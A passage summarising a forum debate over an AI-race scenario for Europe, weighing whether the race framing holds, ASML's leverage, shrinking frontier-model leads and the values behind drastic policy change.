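pmanen thinks the scenario's argument depends most on the assumption that countries are in an AI race. A race ranks countries on one scale, so anything that does not improve a country's rank stops counting. Europe has a large and wealthy market, skilled workers, strong industry, and better relations with the United States and China than they have with each other. Outside a race, these would be bargaining strengths. pmanen's best example is ASML. Both powers depend on its machines, but in the story this mainly gives Washington a reason to seize it. The authors could answer that a valuable asset attracts threats as well as offers, and they do call ASML the only card Europe still holds.

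pmanen also separates how powerful AI will become from whether anyone will win outright. A person can expect AI to transform the world and still expect several countries and companies to share the results. pmanen argued that the case for reshaping Europe around AI needs all of the following to be true:

- economies without the most advanced model would be devastated;
- competing models would be too far behind to prevent this;
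- AI would stop short of a superintelligence that created enough abundance to make such competition irrelevant;
- all this would be likely enough to justify drastic changes to Europe's laws and economy.

Most of this is prediction, but what counts as "likely enough" also depends on what Europeans are willing to give up. Kaltheuner cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the best models' lead over competing models has shrunk from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. On that evidence, a country cut off from the best model could soon use one nearly as good. But the authors expect AI to speed up its own development, in which case a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does today. In their story, the United States and China also ban the most advanced open-source models, which closes off one way of catching up.

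Weiler agreed with much of this and, at pmanen's prompting, added a question to her essay about how different strategies fit with Europe's political factions. She did not share pmanen's initial suspicion that the authors were arguing in bad faith. She knew some of them and was confident they cared about the subject. She wanted to know how supporters of the build-out would respond, and whether the dispute would turn out to rest on differences in values that no evidence could resolve.

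Weiler compared the scenario's authors to Anthropic in her reply to EffectiveAdvocate. She thought both had fallen into the trap of assuming that a race is inevitable and trying to finish at or near the front, whatever the consequences. She added in a footnote that this is a trap only from her own worldview, which people should contest as vigorously as the authors'.
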